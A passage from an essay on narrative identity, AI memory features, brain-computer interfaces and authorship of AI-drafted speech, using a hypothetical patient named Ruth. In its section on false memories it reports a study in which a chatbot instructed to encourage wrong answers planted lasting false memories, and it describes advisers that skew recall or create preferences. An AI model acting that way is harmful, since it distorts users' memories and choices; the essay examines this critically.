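Philosophers disagree about how much the reality constraint excludes. Heersmink (2016), in *Distributed selves*, reads it as requiring consistency with the laws of nature but not with actual events, so false memories can belong to a person's story. *Becoming more oneself?* objects that the two constraints together are too liberal, because conflicting stories can satisfy them. A patient could regard a change in his character as a side effect of brain stimulation or deny that it was one, and both stories would fit the observable facts.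 On Heersmink's reading, if a fake photograph convinced Ruth that she had won a sailing race, the race could become part of who she is. That is hard to accept, even though the belief might well affect what she did.

Schechtman (2026), in *Defending the narrative self*, now puts less weight on matching the historical record. Healthy memory condenses many similar experiences into something useful, and often gets details wrong. Someone who remembers making a brilliant remark that she never made is not far wrong about herself if she often makes such remarks. Schechtman contrasts her with someone who thinks himself generous because he remembers his few generous acts and leaves out the many times he was stingy. Everything he remembers happened, but he will misjudge how others will treat him. Their reactions give him a chance to correct his story. The story's purpose is to let him deal successfully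 with other people, and it fails if he never corrects it.

This is a better test than consistency with the laws of nature, but it depends on other people knowing the truth and being willing to say it. A family can agree on a flattering story for decades. If Ruth takes her sister's complaints to an adviser that shares Ruth's version of events, she may conclude that her sister is wrong.

### People without a story

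Galen Strawson, in *Against Narrativity* (2004), denies that people need a life story. He distinguishes "Diachronic" people, who naturally think of their present self as having existed in the distant past, from "Episodic" people, who don't. Strawson is Episodic. He remembers falling out of a boat and seeing the water rush toward him, and he knows that this happened to the human being he is, but he has no sense that it happened to the self that now remembers it. He says this isn't due to poor memory, and that the past still shapes him, much as a musician's practice shapes her playing without her having to recall it.

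Strawson therefore rejects the claims that people naturally experience their lives as stories and that they must do so to live well. He suspects that philosophers who make these claims are generalising from themselves. *Spectator to One's Own Life* replies that Strawson's own argument rests on a report of what his life is like, and that a life like the one he describes would probably be fragmented and lack integrity.

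Schechtman conceded several of Strawson's points. *Narrativity and medicine* explains that she distinguishes weak, middle and strong senses of having a life narrative. In the middle sense, a person needs only a mostly implicit understanding of how the events of her life fit together, which she can draw on when necessary. Strawson presumably has such an understanding. His objection is convincing against anyone who thinks a good life must feel like a novel, but it does little to weaken the middle version.

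It is also a reason to design products carefully. OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT* describes an annual review available to people who have used the chatbot enough and have turned on both of its memory settings. A Diachronic user may enjoy seeing her year put in order. An Episodic user may feel that a company has turned her life into a story without being asked, but she still needs an accurate memory to know whom she can trust and what she has already tried.

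### Mugs, diaries and cameras

People have always relied on objects and on each other to remember their past. *The narrative self, distributed memory, and evocative objects* (Heersmink, 2017) describes a woman who had owned a mug for nearly 20 years. It reminded her of working in publishing in London and of buying her first house. In another of the paper's examples, a couple try to name a show they saw on their honeymoon more than 40 years earlier. Neither can do it alone, but the wife remembers that John Hanson was in it, and the husband then recalls the title, *Desert Song*.

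Heersmink argues from cases like these that the self is distributed. If a person's life story makes her who she is, and that story depends partly on objects and other people, then they help make her who she is. The dependence comes in degrees. Someone may rarely think about a box of souvenirs in the attic, whereas a person with Alzheimer's disease may need a photograph of an event to recall it. In *Why the Self Does Not Extend*, Harris (2020) rejects arguments for extended selves based on several theories of personal identity. Whether or not the self extends to objects, the mug's owner might lose touch with her years in London if someone threw it away.

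Heersmink notes that external memories are usually static, whereas the brain updates its own. An object that holds memories, such as a mug, also stays on its shelf until somebody picks it up. An AI memory system can change its contents and select when to present them.

### From capture to rewriting

By late 2026 the large chatbots all had some form of long-term memory. Companies have also sold wristbands and pendants that record and summarise their wearers' conversations. Amazon bought one of the makers, Bee, in 2025, and Meta bought another, Limitless. In any such system, what a person said passes through several stages before it comes back to her, and each stage can alter it.

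An AI system can select only from what it has captured. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's memory can draw on saved memories, past chats, files and connected apps. Suppose Ruth writes to her AI adviser after every quarrel with her sister and never after a pleasant evening. The record will mostly describe quarrels, even though every entry is accurate.

Next, the system summarises. In March 2026 Google released a tool for moving memories from other assistants into its own, Gemini. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) points out that software had assembled the log pasted in Google's demonstration from remarks scattered across months of chats, so it recorded an interpretation of what the user meant. *Google upgrades Gemini with Memory summary* (Emirates 24|7, 2026) reports that Gemini's own summary sorts a person's life into categories such as important relationships, professional background,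 and travel. Under "relationships", Ruth's summary might contain the line "has a difficult relationship with her sister", which leaves out what the quarrel was about and that it was worst in the year their mother died.

Ranking then determines which memories affect an answer. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* says that ChatGPT doesn't remember every detail of past chats, and advises users to save anything they always want it to keep in mind. If Ruth asks whom to invite for Christmas, the answer may depend on whether the system retrieves information about her difficult relationship with her sister or about the kind letter her sister sent in the spring.

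The wording of a prompt can matter as much as its content. In an experiment by Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer, people who had watched a film of a car accident estimated the cars' speed differently depending on whether the question used a verb such as "smashed" or "contacted". If an adviser asks Ruth, "Do you want to invite her, after last year?", it reminds her of one Christmas and also suggests how she should regard it.

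Finally, the system may rewrite what it has stored. OpenAI calls its background process for curating memories "dreaming". Gangwar (2026) reports in *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* that since June this process has been able to update memories as time passes. So "Ruth is visiting her sister in May" might become "Ruth visited her sister in May". If Ruth cancelled the trip and didn't mention it, her adviser would have a stored memory of a visit that never happened. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives the company's own figures, in which factual recall rose from 67.9 per cent in 2025 to 82.8 per cent in 2026, a large improvement that still leaves about one failure in six.

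Users can correct some of this. Campbell (2026), in *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you*, reports that Google made Gemini's summary visible and editable in November. With ChatGPT, a user who wants to remove something has to delete it everywhere it appears, because deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory that came from it. The visible summary also doesn't contain everything, according to a reply in the OpenAI forum thread *How Does ChatGPT Decide Which Memories to Retrieve?* that paraphrases the company's guidance. Ruth also has to notice a mistake before she can correct it, and she may have nothing to check the summary against except her own memory, which the adviser has been prompting for years.

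### Distortion without falsehood

An AI can mislead Ruth about her life without storing anything false. Suppose she could recall 1,000 episodes from her past, 300 of them unhappy. Without the AI, she has a 0.2 chance of recalling each one, so on average she recalls 200, of which 60 are unhappy, the same 30 per cent share as in the full set.

Now suppose the adviser resurfaces 100 episodes, perhaps as a daily photograph with a caption. People prefer happy memories, so only 5 of the 100 are unhappy. Ruth recalls a resurfaced episode with probability 0.8 and the rest with probability 0.2 as before. The expected number of unhappy episodes she recalls is

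5 × 0.8 + 295 × 0.2 = 63

and the number of happy ones is

95 × 0.8 + 605 × 0.2 = 197

Unhappy episodes are now 24 per cent of what she recalls. If resurfacing some episodes also lowers the chance of recalling each of the others to 0.1, the share drops to about 20 per cent.

| What the adviser does | Unhappy episodes recalled | Happy episodes recalled | Unhappy share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 140 | 30% |
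| Resurfaces 100, of which 5 are unhappy | 63 | 197 | 24% |
| The same, and neglected episodes fade | 33.5 | 136.5 | 20% |
| Resurfaces 100, of which 60 are unhappy | 96 | 164 | 37% |

In the second row, Ruth recalls slightly more unhappy episodes than she would have without the adviser. She sees her life more positively only because she recalls many more happy ones. The last row is closer to the case where the adviser is told mainly about quarrels.

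Every episode in the table happened, so even a strict rule against false memories would allow all four versions. Schechtman's newer test might catch the problem, because Ruth resembles the man who remembers only his generous acts. But a woman who remembers her life as happier than it was may get on well with other people. She is more likely to go wrong when she uses her memory to decide, for example, whether to go back to a job that made her miserable.

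The probabilities are invented, but there is evidence that recalling some things makes related things harder to recall, an effect psychologists call retrieval-induced forgetting. In 1994 Michael Anderson, Robert Bjork and Elizabeth Bjork had people study pairs such as "fruit–orange" and "fruit–banana" and then practise recalling only some of them. On a later test, people remembered about 38 per cent of the unpractised words from categories they had practised, compared with about 49 per cent of the words from categories they hadn't. This drop is smaller than the halving in the table's third row, and the study tested only lists of words over a short period. Nobody has measured what years of selective reminders do to someone's memory of her life.

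### Memories of things that never happened

AI systems can also add false details. In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people 24 photographs, had them play Pac-Man for two minutes, and then showed them a second set. One group saw the same photographs again. For the others, the researchers had edited 12 of the pictures with AI, turned the pictures into five-second videos, or done both. The edits included adding a military vehicle and changing a woman's expression. Everyone then answered questions about the original photographs.

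| Second set | False memories |
|---|---|
| Original photographs | 18.9% |
| AI videos of the originals | 23.7% |
| AI-edited photographs | 31.4% |
| AI videos of edited photographs | 38.7% |

People who saw videos of edited photographs were also about 1.2 times as confident in their false memories as the control group. The researchers had labelled the second set as AI-enhanced, which evidently didn't prevent the errors. But the pictures showed strangers and public events, and the test came minutes later. Some participants may simply have confused the two sets. Ruth might be harder to fool about her own wedding than about somebody else's, but she might be easier to fool if she had looked at the edited picture every day for ten years.

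A conversation can have a similar effect. In another 2024 experiment by members of the same group, led by Samantha Chan, 200 people watched a video of a robbery. A chatbot built on a language model then asked some of them questions that contained false assumptions, and encouraged wrong answers. These people formed more than three times as many false memories as a control group that had no interview, and 1.7 times as many as people who answered the same questions in a written survey. A week later, their number of false memories had hardly changed. Chan's team had told the chatbot to agree with whatever people said, so an ordinary assistant might do less harm.

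There is weaker evidence that keeping records makes people remember less. Heersmink cites a 2014 study by Linda Henkel, in which museum visitors remembered objects less well if they had photographed them, unless they had zoomed in on part of the object. In 2017 Alixandra Barasch and others found that people who took photographs remembered more of what they saw and less of what they heard, which suggests that a camera mainly redirects attention.

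Heersmink also cites a 2011 paper by Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner, which reported that people remember information less well when they expect a computer to keep it. A large replication project in 2018 failed to reproduce one of the paper's experiments, in which hard trivia questions seemed to make people think of computers, but that failure doesn't bear directly on the claim about memory. In later work by Benjamin Storm's group, people remembered saved information less well only if they thought the computer would save it reliably. If that is right, Ruth will remember less for herself as her adviser becomes more reliable.

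### Stimulating the hippocampus

A memory prosthesis acts earlier, while the brain is still forming the memory. Robert Hampson and colleagues reported the first human trial of such a device in 2018. Their eight patients had epilepsy and already had electrodes in the hippocampus so that doctors could locate their seizures. While each patient played a picture-matching game, the researchers recorded how activity in one part of the hippocampus led to activity in another during successful rounds. They then stimulated the second part with the pattern their model predicted for a successful round. Short-term performance improved by 37 per cent over the patient's baseline, and performance on a longer-term test by 35 per cent.

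In a 2024 trial, the team tried to help 14 patients remember particular kinds of picture, such as animals or buildings. Stimulation made a significant difference in about 22 per cent of the combinations of patient and category, improving memory about twice as often as it worsened it. Both trials tested memory of pictures that patients had seen a short time before, and neither device could implant a memory of a chosen event.

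Even so, a prosthesis that strengthened some kinds of memory and weakened others would select what its owner remembered. Schechtman's concern about deep brain stimulation is that the device changes a person directly, not through anything she has learned or thought about, and *Memory-Modulation* applies this concern to memory. A prosthesis also differs in practice from Ruth's adviser, because she can read the adviser's summary and argue with it but couldn't inspect the memories her hippocampus would have formed without the electrodes.

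### Help for failing and ordinary memories

The best evidence for recording technology comes from people whose memory is failing. SenseCam, a small camera worn around the neck, takes pictures at intervals or when its sensors detect a change. Heersmink describes a 2007 study in which looking through these pictures helped a patient with amnesia remember events, in both the short and the long term. In another project, researchers and families made video biographies for twelve people with Alzheimer's disease or mild cognitive impairment, using photographs, home movies, letters and music. Relatives saw the videos as a way of preserving the person. These were small studies, and a family's approval isn't a measure of memory. But an imperfect selection may be far better than none for someone who would otherwise lose the events.

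The same researchers found that it matters who selects the pictures. They gave five patients the full set of SenseCam pictures and a version with only 24 of them, which the patient's partner had chosen and narrated. Three preferred the full set. One woman was annoyed because her partner had picked things that mattered to him. An AI could also pick things that don't matter to the patient, and if it selected pictures by how long people looked at them, its choices might not matter to anyone.

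Unaided human memory is also imperfect, so it would be unfair to compare AI memory with a perfect human one. In a recent replication of Loftus's "lost in the mall" experiment, 35 per cent of participants reported a false memory of getting lost in a shopping centre as a child. Strawson writes that memory "deletes, abridges, edits, reorders, italicizes", though he denies that this always amounts to falsification. One of his examples is John Dean, who testified from memory about his conversations with President Nixon. Tapes of the conversations later showed that Dean was right about people's positions but often wrong about what they had said.

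Other people have always helped to shape a person's life story. Schechtman draws on the psychologist Robyn Fivush, who argues that children learn to organise their memories by going over the day with adults. For example, a child says "strawberries", and a parent supplies the trip to the shop, the refusal to share and the apology to a brother. Ruth's adviser would join a process that began before she could read, although a parent had usually been present at the events they discussed.

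Like Nixon's tapes, a complete recording could correct Ruth's mistakes. She may be certain that her sister never visited her in hospital when the recording shows two visits. Not everyone will want this. Heersmink quotes the philosopher Luciano Floridi's warning that the more memories people store outside themselves, the less freedom they have to define who they are. Heersmink would let people edit their records, and he thinks a record that supports someone's life story should be selective anyway. But if Ruth deleted the hospital visits because they spoiled her story, she would lose the best evidence that the story was wrong. She could avoid this by editing a summary and keeping the original recordings somewhere the AI couldn't change them.

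The adviser could also show Ruth some episodes at random. In the example of the 1,000 episodes, a random 100 would contain about 30 unhappy ones, so the unhappy share of what she recalled would stay at about 30 per cent. The drawback is that she would sometimes open her phone to a photograph from the week her mother died.

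## Who acts and who speaks when a device shares control

An AI that selects Ruth's memories affects what she does only when she acts on them, but a device that moves her arm or speaks for her takes part in the act itself. Suppose that while Ruth is waiting for her next operation, she loses the use of her right arm and then her speech to the disease. Her doctors give her a robotic arm and a synthetic voice that respond to her brain signals, and an AI fills in whatever the signals leave unclear. One morning the arm picks up a cup of coffee, and the voice tells her sister that she will come for Christmas. We could ask Ruth whether she did these things, but experiments with similar devices show that people can be wrong about what they have done.

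### Where the feeling of acting comes from

The sense of agency is the experience of causing an action and its effects. According to the most widely used explanation, the comparator model, when the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also predicts what the movement will look and feel like, then compares that prediction with sensory feedback. If they match, the person feels that she acted. If the movement comes late or goes the wrong way, the feeling weakens. When somebody else lifts her arm, her brain receives feedback it didn't predict, so she doesn't feel that she moved it.

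People also work out after the fact whether they did something. If Ruth thinks of switching on a lamp, the lamp comes on, and she can see no other cause, she will probably assume that she did it. *How using brain-machine interfaces influences the human sense of agency* (Caspar, De Beir and colleagues, 2021) describes a theory that combines these ideas, in which the brain infers agency from whatever cues it has. If so, a device that supplies the right cues could make people feel they did something they didn't do.

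Researchers usually measure the sense of agency by asking people to rate it. The other common measure, intentional binding, relies on time perception. In 2002 Patrick Haggard and his colleagues asked people to judge the timing of a key press and the tone that followed it. The gap seemed shorter when people pressed the key voluntarily than when a magnetic pulse to the brain made the finger move. Many researchers have since treated a shortened gap as a sign of agency that doesn't depend on what people say about themselves.

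People's estimates of the delay between an action and its result may not be a good sign of how much control they feel. In *Sense of Agency in Closed-loop Muscle Stimulation* (Gehrke, Terfurth and Gramann, 2024), ten people tapped a screen in three ways: by themselves, with an electrical stimulator that moved a finger at a time they hadn't chosen, and with a stimulator that responded to the brain activity that precedes a voluntary movement. On average they underestimated the delay between the tap and a tone by 161, 135 and 162 milliseconds respectively, and the differences were not statistically reliable. Their ratings of control differed clearly, with the unassisted taps highest and the involuntary ones lowest. Ten people are too few to rule out a modest effect on time perception. But Caspar and colleagues had 27 people press a key with their own finger and with a robotic hand that responded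 to imagined movement, and also found no overall difference in judged delays. Those judgements also weren't related to how much control people said they had over the robotic hand.

Other experiments found the same shortening when people merely watched a replay of their own earlier actions. The shortening may show only that a person believes one event caused another. Ratings are also flawed, since people may report what they think the equipment is supposed to do, but at least they are being asked about the right thing.

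### How an AI joins in a movement

Engineers call an arrangement like Ruth's shared control. The simplest version blends two commands:

u = (1 − α)·u_user + α·u_AI

Here u_user is the command decoded from the person's signals, u_AI is the command the AI would give, and u is what the device does. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the AI's share. Suppose Ruth wants the tea on her left, and her signals would move the arm left at 4 centimetres a second. The AI predicts that she wants the coffee on her right, and would move the arm right at the same speed. If α is 0.25, the arm moves left at 2 centimetres a second. If α is 0.5, it stays still, and if α is 0.75, it moves right at 2 centimetres a second, towards the coffee.

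If the AI also predicts tea, the arm moves left at 4 centimetres a second whatever α is. So α determines whose command prevails when the person and the AI conflict, but how often they conflict depends on how well the AI guesses what the person wants.

Many devices divide the work between user and machine instead of averaging their commands. In *Shared Control of Bimanual Robotic Limbs With a Brain-Machine Interface for Self-Feeding*, the user chooses which food to eat and how big a piece to cut, and a pair of robotic arms does the rest. *A Comprehensive Review of Endogenous EEG-Based BCIs for Dynamic Device Control* describes devices ranging from those that only give the user sensor information to those that largely run themselves.

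An AI that helps someone reach a goal has to work out what the goal is. Eduardo Fernández, a neuroengineer quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025), points out that once a system knows the goal, the movements that lead to it are often quite predictable. One way to infer the goal is to use Bayes' rule:

P(goal | signals) ∝ P(signals | goal) × P(goal)

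The probability of a goal, given the signals, is proportional to how likely those signals would be if she had that goal, multiplied by how likely the goal was beforehand. Suppose each burst of Ruth's brain signals is three times as likely if she wants tea as if she wants coffee. If the AI initially treats the two drinks as equally likely, it will put the probability of tea at 75 per cent after one burst and 90 per cent after two. But if it has learned that she takes coffee nine mornings out of ten, two bursts raise the probability of tea only to 50 per cent, and it takes a third to reach 75. Ruth can still have tea, but she has to want it more persistently than she would coffee.

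### The UCLA copilot

Engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles, built a system of this kind, which they call an AI copilot. According to UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025), four people tested it, three without impairments and one paralysed from the waist down. They wore caps that recorded electrical activity from the scalp (EEG), which needs no surgery but gives a much noisier signal than an implant. In one task they moved a cursor to eight targets and held it on each for half a second. In the other they used a robotic arm to move four blocks to marked positions.

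The cursor copilot was a neural network that had learned by trial and error to steer towards likely targets. With its help, the unimpaired participants hit targets 2.1 times as fast and the paralysed participant 3.9 times as fast, according to the review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*. The arm's copilot used a camera to find the blocks and the places to put them. The paralysed man moved all four blocks in about six and a half minutes with the copilot and couldn't complete the task without it. The review gives his success rate with the copilot as 93 per cent.

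The supplement to *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025) makes the paper's result look less secure. In a shorter task, moving one block to one place, the paralysed man succeeded in 10 of 32 attempts with the copilot and in none of 32 without it. He may have done better in the longer task because he could go back and correct mistakes. The team had also tried two other paralysed people for a day each, but their EEG didn't respond clearly enough when they attempted leg movements, the only commands the team tested with paralysed participants. So the 3.9-fold gain comes from one man whose signals were already usable. It is still a large gain for him, and the difference between 10 successes and none in the shorter task is hard to dismiss.

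The supplement also shows that the man's control ended when the arm came within 2.54 centimetres of the centre of an available block. The arm then picked up the block by itself. The blocks were at least 12 centimetres apart, so this usually worked, but on one early trial the arm took the wrong block. In Carle Illinois College of Medicine's *AI-Powered Co-pilot Offers New Autonomy for People with Paralysis* (2025), a member of the team said that more general AI models could make copilots much better at inferring intent. Such models would also let a copilot consider many more goals than four blocks, but if the brain signals were still as weak, the copilot would have to rely more on what people usually want.

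### When the hand does the opposite

The comparator model is hard to test on people who can move normally, because they almost always see and feel the movements they intend. *Sense of Agency for intracortical brain machine interfaces* (Serino, Bockbrader and colleagues, 2022) reported a way round this with a man in his twenties whose hands were paralysed by a spinal injury. He had an implant in the part of his brain that controls hand movement. A computer decoded the movement from its signals, and a sleeve of electrodes stimulated his forearm muscles so that his own hand made that movement.

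The researchers hid his hand under a screen that showed a virtual one. On each trial they asked him to open or close his hand, or to bend or straighten his thumb. Once the computer had decoded his attempt, the sleeve made his real hand perform either that movement or its opposite. The virtual hand also showed one or the other, independently of what his real hand did. He then said whether he had generated the movement.

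| What he felt | What he saw | "Yes, it was me" |
|---|---|---|
| Intended movement | Intended movement | 100% |
| Intended movement | Opposite | 68.9% |
| Opposite | Intended movement | 52.2% |
| Opposite | Opposite | 7.6% |

This is close to what the comparator model predicts, with touch and muscle sense counting somewhat more than sight. But the man was an unusually practised user, and electrical stimulation doesn't feel like ordinary movement, so other people might weigh these senses differently.

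The sleeve also affected the signals the computer read. After the sleeve moved his hand, activity in his motor cortex resembled that movement more than the one he had intended. When the sleeve made the opposite movement, the decoder found less evidence of his intention and more of the opposite one. An AI that checked his brain half a second after acting might therefore mistake the effect of its own action for his agreement. Ruth's adviser suggested films for months before it created the preference it later detected, but a robotic arm with good feedback might do something similar within a second.

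Two trials with identical feedback could still feel different to him. *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity* (Bertoni, Noel and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the trials in which sight and touch conflicted. His answers depended partly on where a brain rhythm of about eight cycles a second was in its cycle a quarter of a second before the hand moved. The strength of the rhythm made no difference. The researchers suggest that motor areas use such rhythms to send predictions to sensory areas, though nobody has yet altered the rhythm to see whether the feeling of agency changes. If the researchers are right, whether Ruth feels that she picked up the cup could depend partly on when the arm started to move.

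### Whether more help means less agency

In 2012 Bruno Berberian and his colleagues had people supervise a simulated aircraft with different amounts of automation and found that the more the system did, the less in control people felt. A 2025 study of assistive robots by Collier, Narayan and Admoni found the same pattern, even though the extra help made people more successful.

Timing can soften this effect. Davis, Abbott and Stuart (2025), in *Agency-preserving robotic assistance for grasp slip recovery in body-powered prostheses*, tested 20 able-bodied people on a simulator of a prosthetic gripper that the wearer works by moving the opposite shoulder. The gripper held a virtual object. When the floor beneath it vanished, the wearer had to squeeze before the object slid far. A robotic reflex added a squeeze after a delay of 0 to 600 milliseconds, and the wearer could feel this squeeze through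 the cable.

People felt least in control when the robot helped immediately. Their sense of control grew as the delay approached their own reaction time, typically 380 milliseconds, and was strongest on average at delays of 400 and 500 milliseconds. It may have declined again at longer delays. Most people knew the robot was helping, and some called the well-timed help "natural" and "synchronous", but at every delay they felt less in control than when they had no help. Delay also made the help less effective. Immediate help shortened the object's slide by an average of 25 centimetres, while help after 500 milliseconds shortened it by only 2.5.

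*Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict the older finding. Thirty healthy adults, working in pairs, used robots to fetch food and drink in a simulated kitchen. In the least automated mode, they steered by looking at parts of the screen, selected objects with their eyes, and chose between two actions by imagining movements. In the shared mode, they looked at a destination and the robot drove itself there. In the fully automated mode, they only chose a meal and a drink, again by imagining movements.

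The introduction says that people rated the least automated mode significantly worse for agency, but the results don't support this. Positive feelings of agency differed across the modes overall, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.046), and no two modes differed reliably after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Full automation had the lowest average, and its difference from the shared mode came closest to significance (p = 0.065). If anything, this agrees with the older finding about full automation. Surprisingly, people who directed every step didn't feel clearly more in control than those who left control to the robot.

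A likely reason is that pairs failed so often in the least automated mode. They completed the task in 2 of 15 attempts, compared with 12 of 15 in the shared mode and 10 of 15 with full automation. Giving more commands doesn't make people feel in control if the decoder keeps getting them wrong, and this EEG decoder was right only 59 per cent of the time when choosing between two options, where chance is 50 per cent.

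Help probably weakens a person's sense of agency when it interferes with control that already works, and may strengthen it when it repairs control that doesn't. Berberian's volunteers and Davis's participants had controls that worked reliably, so assistance could mostly only reduce their sense of agency. Davis and colleagues cite experiments in which people had to use a system with an unpredictable lag, and help that improved their performance also increased their sense of agency. Caspar and colleagues likewise found that people felt more in control of the robotic hand when the computer read their signals more accurately, although nobody had told them their scores. On this account, the paralysed man at UCLA could feel more in control with the copilot than without it, even though the AI was doing more of the work. Ruth's implant would be more likely to weaken her sense of agency, because it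 ranks options that she could already rank herself.

### Feeling without influence, and influence without feeling

Bertoni and colleagues found that people's ratings of their own agency may not reliably show whether they are influencing a device. The researchers trained 30 healthy people to close a virtual hand by imagining the movement while an EEG cap recorded their brain activity. Once everyone was convinced that the system worked, the researchers made two-thirds of the trials fake. On those trials, the hand closed a few seconds after a cue, whatever the person's brain was doing. Participants rated their feeling of having generated the movement at an average of 5.75 out of 9 on the fake trials and 5.57 on the real ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. None of the participants had noticed the trick when the researchers explained it at the end.

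The participants' mistake was understandable. The real system was slow and somewhat unpredictable, so a random delay looked normal, and the hand always did what they were trying to make it do. A good assistive device would behave the same way. If Ruth's arm learned her routine well enough to fetch her coffee at eight every morning without reading her brain at all, she might feel that she was moving it, and find out that she wasn't only when she wanted tea and it fetched coffee anyway.

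Several participants in Gehrke's experiment made the reverse error. They described the stimulator as random, although it was responding to their own brain activity. One considered whether brain waves were controlling it and decided that they weren't. These people were partly right, because the classifier made mistakes and mistimed some of the stimulation, but they had more influence over the device than they believed.

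In facilitated communication, which became popular around 1990, a helper supported the hand of someone with severe autism or another disability while the person typed. Some people who had never spoken appeared to write fluent sentences. But when researchers showed the helper and the typist different pictures, the typed answers matched what the helper had seen. Most helpers believed they had only been steadying the hand, and families had unknowingly spent years talking to the helpers.

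### What a language model adds to speech

Ruth's synthetic voice raises the same worry, because a language model helps determine what her sister hears. In the mildest case, the model only helps to identify words. A decoder estimates which sounds or words a person is trying to say, and the model favours sequences that are common in the language. In 2021 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, used a vocabulary of 50 words to decode sentences from the brain activity of a man who had lost his speech after a stroke. The language model reduced the median word error rate from 60.5 per cent to 25.6 per cent.

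The model improves the average sentence by making unusual ones less likely to come out as intended. If Ruth, a vet, tries to say that a client's cat hates Handel, she may hear her voice say that it hates handling, which is what a vet would normally say. This error is harder to spot than a garbled word because the sentence still makes sense.

Engineers can leave out the language model, but they lose its help. In 2025 researchers at the University of California, Davis, reported an interface that turned a man's brain signals directly into a voice almost instantly. He could stress a word, turn a statement into a question and sing simple tunes. Listeners understood nearly 60 per cent of his words, far more than they could without the interface but too few for an easy conversation.

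A model that completes sentences also contributes some of the content. If Ruth starts "I'm sorry that", the model might suggest "I missed your call" when she was going to apologise for something much more serious. The opinionated writing assistants described earlier shifted users' views even when the users accepted none of the suggestions, and those users could type at full speed. Someone who needs a minute to spell out a reply has a strong reason to accept a suggestion that is nearly right.

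Some people already answer with whole replies drafted by AI. Bradford Smith, who has ALS and cannot speak, was the third person to receive a Neuralink implant. MIT Technology Review reported in 2025 that he used it to control a computer, including an app that listened to conversations and offered him replies from the chatbot Grok in a copy of his old voice. When a friend wanted gift ideas for a girlfriend who loved horses, Smith chose the app's suggestion of a bouquet of carrots. The magazine said that these replies weren't really his thoughts, but that choosing one took a single click, while typing an answer could take minutes. When someone online asked about another of his messages, Smith said that he had used AI to draft it and was responsible for the content.

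### Four tests of authorship

Under the test of origination, a remark belongs to whoever thought of it, so the carrot joke was Grok's, not Smith's. Researchers can sometimes check the result, which is an advantage of this test. They could give Ruth information that the AI doesn't have, as they did with the helpers and typists, and see whether it comes out in her voice. But the test is too strict as a general rule. People read out speeches that others wrote and send birthday cards with printed verses, and the greeting is still understood to be from the sender.

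If endorsement is the test, more counts as a person's own. Smith picked the joke because he liked it, so it became his. But people endorse things easily. In 2012 Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg ran a survey of moral opinions and used a magic trick to reverse some of the statements after people had answered. Sixty-nine per cent missed at least one of two reversals, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had just said. If Ruth's voice said something she hadn't meant, she might find it reasonable and defend it.

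Rejecting a remark or a movement requires less of the user, who only has to be able to stop it. Whether she can depends on the device's design and timing. In Douglas's kitchen, people could cancel an action by clenching their jaw, but the robot then carried out the other action automatically, so they couldn't refuse both. Gehrke and colleagues describe an experiment in which people could cancel a movement they had started to prepare only until about 200 milliseconds before it began. In a different experiment, stimulation that moved people's fingers about 80 milliseconds early best preserved their sense of agency. If both figures apply to the same movement, a device that acts 80 milliseconds early does so after the person can no longer stop, but one that acts half a second early takes away her chance to stop.

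The last test is whether the output matches what the person meant. This is the right standard for an interface that corrects words, and it shows what is wrong with the sentence about Handel. It is harder to apply to Smith, who may have had no gift in mind until he saw the options, and so may have had no earlier meaning for the reply to match.

### Promises, testimony and blame

Suppose the AI drafts "Yes, I'll come for Christmas", and Ruth's sister hears it in Ruth's voice. The tests lead to different conclusions about this sentence and others like it.

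| Test | A promise | Testimony | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origination | Binds her only if the offer was her idea | Counts only for what came from her own knowledge | Falls on her only for ideas that were hers |
| Endorsement | Binds her if she approved it | Is hers if she vouches for it | Falls on her for what she approved |
| Ability to reject | Binds her if she could have stopped it | Is hers if she let it stand | Falls on her for what she could have prevented |
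| Fidelity | Binds her only if she meant it | Excludes errors of decoding | Excludes insults she never intended |

Endorsement seems the best test of whether Ruth has made a promise, as long as she understood the words and had a real chance to refuse. A couple who repeat vows from a prayer book are married, although neither of them wrote the vows. If Ruth saw the draft and chose it, she has promised to come. If the decoder misread her and she noticed only when her sister thanked her, she hasn't promised, but she should tell her sister quickly. Somebody ought to pay for any train ticket her sister has already bought. That could reasonably be the company that made the interface, if it knew about such errors and gave Ruth no time to check.

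Testimony has to originate in the speaker's own knowledge, even if an AI supplies the wording. When Ruth tells a court that a dog was already limping on Tuesday, her word is useful because she saw the dog. If the AI filled in "Tuesday" from her appointment book and she approved it because it sounded right, the court has learned only what was in the appointment book. Her approval adds nothing unless she remembers the day.

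Blame depends mainly on what a person could have foreseen and prevented. Ruth isn't to blame if the arm knocks hot coffee over a guest because of a fault she couldn't have known about. She might be to blame if it had done so twice before and she kept using it near people, like a driver who ignored failing brakes. If she clicks on a cruel reply because it is funny, the fact that the AI suggested it doesn't excuse her. But she is less to blame for a command that comes from a passing angry thought, the case that worried Erler and Müller, if the arm acts before she can stop it. Whoever chose to make the arm that quick then bears more of the blame. So does whoever sets a distance like UCLA's 2.54 centimetres, which determines how close the hand can stray to the wrong object before the arm takes it.

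Ruth's feelings about the act are weak evidence in any of these cases. Bertoni's participants would have taken responsibility for movements they hadn't caused, and some of Gehrke's would have denied causing movements that their own brains had triggered. A record of the decoded signals, the AI's drafts and the options Ruth turned down would be better evidence, though a record of commands alone would not show how much choice she really had.

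Even a complete record might not satisfy her sister. An apology is partly a promise to behave better, and Ruth can make that promise by choosing a draft. But it is also meant to show that she understands what she did. If the AI worked out from old messages what Ruth should be sorry for, and Ruth chose the draft it wrote, her sister would have an apology from Ruth but still not know whether Ruth remembered the quarrel.

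## Whether a decision made with an AI is the person's own

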